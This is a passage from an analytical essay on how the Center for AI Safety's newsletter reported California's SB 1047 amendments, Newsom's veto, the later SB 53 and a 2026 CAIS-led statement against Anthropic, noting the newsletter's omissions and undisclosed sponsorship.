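| Delete section 22605, on public prices | No such section | Met |
| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Quality is a relevant factor | Met |
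| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Broad protection, including contractors | Refused |

For enforcement before harm occurred, the legislature largely swapped the conditions for fines and court orders. The July text allowed fines for any violation from 2026, but a court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for the large fines, but no longer for court orders. The maximum fines did not change.

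The newsletter's editors misdescribed Anthropic's request as removing civil penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk, which is close to what the legislature did. Anthropic had wanted to keep enforcement against companies that failed to publish a safety plan, didn't follow it or lied about it. In that respect the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic had asked. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* simplified the request in a similar way, reporting that only 17% of voters agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe.

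The state's existing Government Operations Agency took over much of the Division's work. From 2027 it would update the computing thresholds each year, set binding rules for audits and issue guidance that developers had to consider. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, grew from five members to nine and would have to approve the thresholds, rules and guidance. Developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the thresholds, but the final text also let it lower them.

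The amendments kept the customer checks but cut the penalty for a cloud company's first violation from as much as 10% of a model's computing costs to $50,000. They also removed the price rules. Economic Security California Action had pressed for those rules in the spring, and its director still urged Newsom to sign the bill after their removal.

In issue 40, the editors wrote that the committee had passed the bill with "significant amendments" responding to Anthropic and others, but they described none of them. They may not have had the new text, since LegiScan dates the first amended version to 19 August and a second to 22 August. But Wiener had already announced the main changes, including the removal of the Division and the perjury penalty. Reporting these concessions to critics would have helped the bill's case.

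On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic liked the requirement that companies adopt safety plans and be honest about them, but still worried that court orders and the agency's audit rules could bring back pre-harm enforcement. It also said the legislature had not addressed its concerns about customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers.

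Amodei also criticised the campaign. He thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents, who included the Action Fund, had "underrated" the need to avoid burdensome rules "until very late in the process". His letter was still the most favourable assessment the bill had received from a leading AI company, but the editors did not mention it in the next issue.

### Issue 41 and the passage of the bill

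The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hendrycks called the Assembly vote "a landmark moment for AI safety", and Calvin spoke for the Action Fund in the same release. In issue 41 of its newsletter, on 11 September, the Center for AI Safety gave the passage only one entry in a list of links. It included no vote counts and wrote that the bill was "headed to Governor Newsom's desk", although the bill had reached him two days earlier.

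Further down, under "Opinion", the editors linked to letters of support from academics and from more than 100 employees of leading AI companies, and mentioned an endorsement by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They named no opponent and did not disclose the sponsorship. They also left out a surprising supporter, Elon Musk, who had endorsed the bill in late August. According to The American Prospect, Hendrycks wrote in Time that Musk endorsed the bill days after the two discussed it.

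Another link in issue 41 pointed to experts who thought SB 1047 could strengthen EU regulation. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #60*, from around the start of September, appears to cover the same report, by the news site Euractiv. It also gave the case for the bill first, but then reported that Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill and feared it would harm open-source AI and innovation in California, and that critics wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It covered this opposition in two sentences, so lack of space doesn't explain why issue 41 left the opponents out.

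The Future of Life Institute did not sponsor SB 1047, but its general newsletter was hardly neutral either. *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* listed eight sources of support, including Anthropic's letter and the 77% poll, without noting who had commissioned the poll. It named OpenAI as an opponent but dismissed much of the opposition as misleading. An organisation could evidently cover the bill one-sidedly simply because it wanted the bill to pass.

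## The veto and what the newsletter said afterwards

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that companies must adopt safety protocols. He also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, unlike opponents who wanted to leave AI safety to the federal government. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate, its possible downsides and how little evidence he thought supported it.

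### Newsom's objections and the supporters' replies

Newsom doubted that computing power and cost were good measures of danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, collected replies on his blog, thezvi. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as sparing start-ups. Another commentator, Michael Cohen, asked why the state could not start with the biggest models and extend the law later. These are good arguments for preferring the bill to no law, but Newsom had found a real gap in it. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but could not have changed the $100 million condition, so a cheap and dangerous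 model would have stayed exempt until the legislature amended the law.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Reporters quoted by Mowshowitz said that small models sometimes help to run power grids or handle medical records, while large ones may answer customer service questions.

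Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not regulate functions. Its test was whether a model was safe to release, because people can turn a general-purpose model to almost any use, and nobody can enforce limits on use once its weights are public. The two men were partly talking about different harms. Regulating a hospital's use of AI makes sense if the worry is a bad decision about a patient, but when the worry is that someone gets help building a biological weapon, it hardly matters that the model was meant for customer service. SB 1047 was about the second kind of harm, so this objection largely did not apply to it.

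Some opponents of the bill also disliked the alternative of regulating uses of AI. Dean Ball, who had helped to word the September poll, warned that such rules could be far more burdensome, and pointed out that applicants for state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

The veto message gives innovation only a clause, about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. Newsom had said more earlier that month at Dreamforce, a technology conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said there that the bill had generated outsized public discourse. Mowshowitz recalled that Newsom had also warned of a "chilling effect", and replied that the bill mainly required companies spending $100 million on a model to publish a safety protocol and follow it. This describes the bill's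 core fairly, but leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement.

Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and said the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", by which he apparently meant a study of how AI capabilities were developing. He pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his agencies' work on threats to infrastructure.

The bill's author and sponsors answered the same day in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to craft it. That appeals to authority without supplying the evidence. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund made a better argument, that waiting was a gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Newsom had accepted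 much of this when he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he never said how much evidence would be enough.

Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised this criticism while there was time to change the bill. Many supporters doubted that Newsom meant it. Piper asked whether a single person in California believed he had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models, and suspected the real reason was lobbying, presidential ambitions or a sincere fear for the industry. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects, and who heard many companies call it dangerous, may have decided that a veto was safer.

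### What issue 42 reported

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the veto on 1 October in issue 42, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The lead story, three short paragraphs long, summed up Newsom's veto message in one sentence: "Newsom states that SB 1047 is not comprehensive enough." It supported this with two quotations, one about a false sense of security and one about high-risk deployment.

The summary has some basis in Newsom's words. According to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*, he said in a statement that the bill fell short of being flexible and comprehensive. But he also thought it was too strict in some respects, and the editors left that out. Both of their quotations from his message stop just before he says so. He warns about innovation in the sentence after "false sense of security", and he objects to stringent standards for basic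 functions in the sentence after "sensitive data".

A subscriber would have thought that Newsom wanted a tougher bill. The editors also omitted his call for evidence and his agreement that California should act before a catastrophe. That agreement was useful to the bill's supporters, so some of the omissions probably came from haste or lack of space.

The next story in the same issue was relevant to Newsom's first objection, though the editors did not make the connection. It described o1, a new OpenAI model that performed better the longer it spent working on a question. The editors wrote that future models might get around the limits of training by using more computing power when they answer. If so, the cost of training, which SB 1047 used to decide which models to cover, would become a poorer guide to what a model could do.

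The newsletter disclosed the sponsorship in brackets at the end of the first paragraph: "CAIS Action Fund was a co-sponsor of SB 1047." This was easier to spot than the disclosure in August. Two paragraphs later, however, it quoted Wiener, the bill's author, and then linked to statements from "other sponsors", as if he were one too. A reader new to the subject could easily have concluded that a sponsor was someone who had backed the bill in the legislature.

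The editors chose three investors to represent the bill's opponents. They wrote that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had celebrated the veto, as had Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, whom they identified as "major Newsom donors" with a financial stake in the industry. The donations and financial interests were relevant, but the editors gave none of the three men's reasons and mentioned no opponent without an investor's stake.

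Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom on the day of the veto for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce also welcomed the decision, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The newsletter's editors did not mention Pelosi or the other congressional Democrats who had asked for a veto. Leaving them out made the opposition look more like a group of rich men protecting their investments than it was.

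The editors also did not mention what Newsom planned to do next. On the day of the veto, he announced that three experts would help the state develop "responsible guardrails" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. He also ordered state agencies to widen their assessment of catastrophic risks. In his statement, which the editors quoted, Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group. The omission was the most consequential in the issue, because the group's work led to the law that California passed a year later.

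### A comparison with Georgetown's newsletter

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covered the veto in its own newsletter on 17 October. Friedland (2024) used about 220 words, almost exactly as many as the CAIS editors, and found room for much more:

| | CAIS, 1 October | CSET, 17 October |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's stated reasons | Size and deployment | Size and deployment |
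| Other explanations for the veto | None stated, but calls two opponents "major Newsom donors" | Industry lobbying and opposition from members of Congress, attributed to observers |
| Opponents named | Andreessen, Hoffman, Conway | OpenAI, with its arguments |
| Amendments | Not mentioned | Mentioned, with the support they won |
| Newsom's other AI measures | Not mentioned | Two laws he signed and a link to his new initiatives |

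Friedland had two more weeks than the CAIS editors, which helped with the explanations, but most of the rest of what he reported was public by 1 October. He wrongly counted Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, when it had only said that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. He also left out Newsom's arguments about innovation and evidence, so the CAIS editors did not necessarily omit them because of the sponsorship. The sponsorship is a likelier explanation for which opponents they mentioned.

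### Elon Musk and issue 44

The newsletter mentioned the bill again in November 2024, after Donald Trump's election. *The Trump Circle on AI Safety*, issue 44, called Elon Musk the most prominent advocate of AI safety close to Trump and cited his support for SB 1047 as evidence that he took the issue seriously. It did not disclose that the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation had sponsored the bill.

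A reader objected in the comments that the newsletter had also failed to mention that Hendrycks was an adviser to Musk's company xAI. The reader added that Musk had business interests in AI and had shown an interest in deregulation. Hendrycks received only a token salary and no equity, so the financial conflict was slight. But his newsletter was praising a man he advised, and it should have disclosed that.

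The same issue reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's freely available models, and the editors concluded that developers should not publish the weights of models with "military-relevant capabilities". In August they had defended SB 1047 by saying that it would not prevent open releases. The two positions are compatible, because a bill can allow something that its supporters think unwise. But open-source critics who suspected that the bill's supporters wanted fewer open models had some basis for that suspicion.

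### SB 53

Newsom's expert group published its final report in June 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). It recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

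*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, issue 63 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called SB-53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Its summary of SB-53's requirements supports that description, and is much more detailed than anything the newsletter had written about SB 1047's final text.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with outside audits | Yes, without outside audits |
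| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including contractors | New protection for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for a developer's first violation | 10% of a model's computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

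For a model just above SB 1047's $100 million threshold, that bill's maximum penalty would have been about $10 million, ten times SB 53's. But SB 53 adds some duties. Developers must send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and must not lie about those risks or how they manage them.

In 2024, the legislature had refused three requests from Anthropic, on reporting deadlines, whistleblowers and cloud customers. SB 53 met all three, and Anthropic endorsed it. The editors reported the endorsement without mentioning this history.

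The new law also helps show which of Newsom's objections mattered. It still applies to the developers of the most advanced models, whatever people use them for, so Newsom signed a law with the two flaws that issue 42 had presented as his reasons for the veto. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) stressed that the law built on the expert report and let the industry "continue to thrive", which matches the two objections that the editors had left out. Mowshowitz was probably right that a more comprehensive bill would not have won Newsom over, but he was wrong to expect Newsom to regulate uses instead.

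In issue 63, the editors also gave a new explanation of the veto, writing that Newsom had acted "under pressure from national Democratic leadership and industry lobbying". In issue 42, they had only hinted at influence by identifying two opponents as donors, although on the day of the veto one of the bill's sponsors had blamed the technology industry's "power and influence".

The claim is plausible but too confident. Pelosi was a former Speaker, and the other Democrats known to have asked for a veto were members of Congress from California, which is weak support for the phrase "national leadership". The editors cited no evidence that this pressure decided the matter, whereas Friedland had attributed a similar view to observers. They also described only one side's lobbying. KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides, along with members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities, had pressed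 the governor's office. The sponsors said in their own release that more than 4,000 supporters had called his office in September.

Encode (previously Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two were former partners of the Action Fund, which did not sponsor the bill itself, so the editors had no sponsorship of it to disclose. But they explained why SB 1047 had failed without saying that the Action Fund, CAIS's sister organisation, had been on the losing side.

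### The statement about Anthropic

The newsletter handled CAIS's role differently in November 2026, when CAIS was campaigning against Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a website published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CAIS had organised the statement, which also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

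CAIS was less direct about this elsewhere. Its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said that CAIS had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. The statement's website names no organiser, but both contact addresses use CAIS's domain, safe.ai, and Hendrycks is the last signatory listed.

In issue 86, on 24 November, the newsletter's writers were franker. Introducing the statement in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that it "was led by CAIS". The headline does not identify the accuser, and Hendrycks was reporting on a campaign run by his own organisation. But anyone who read the story could see that its publisher was behind the statement, without knowing what a sponsor does in California.
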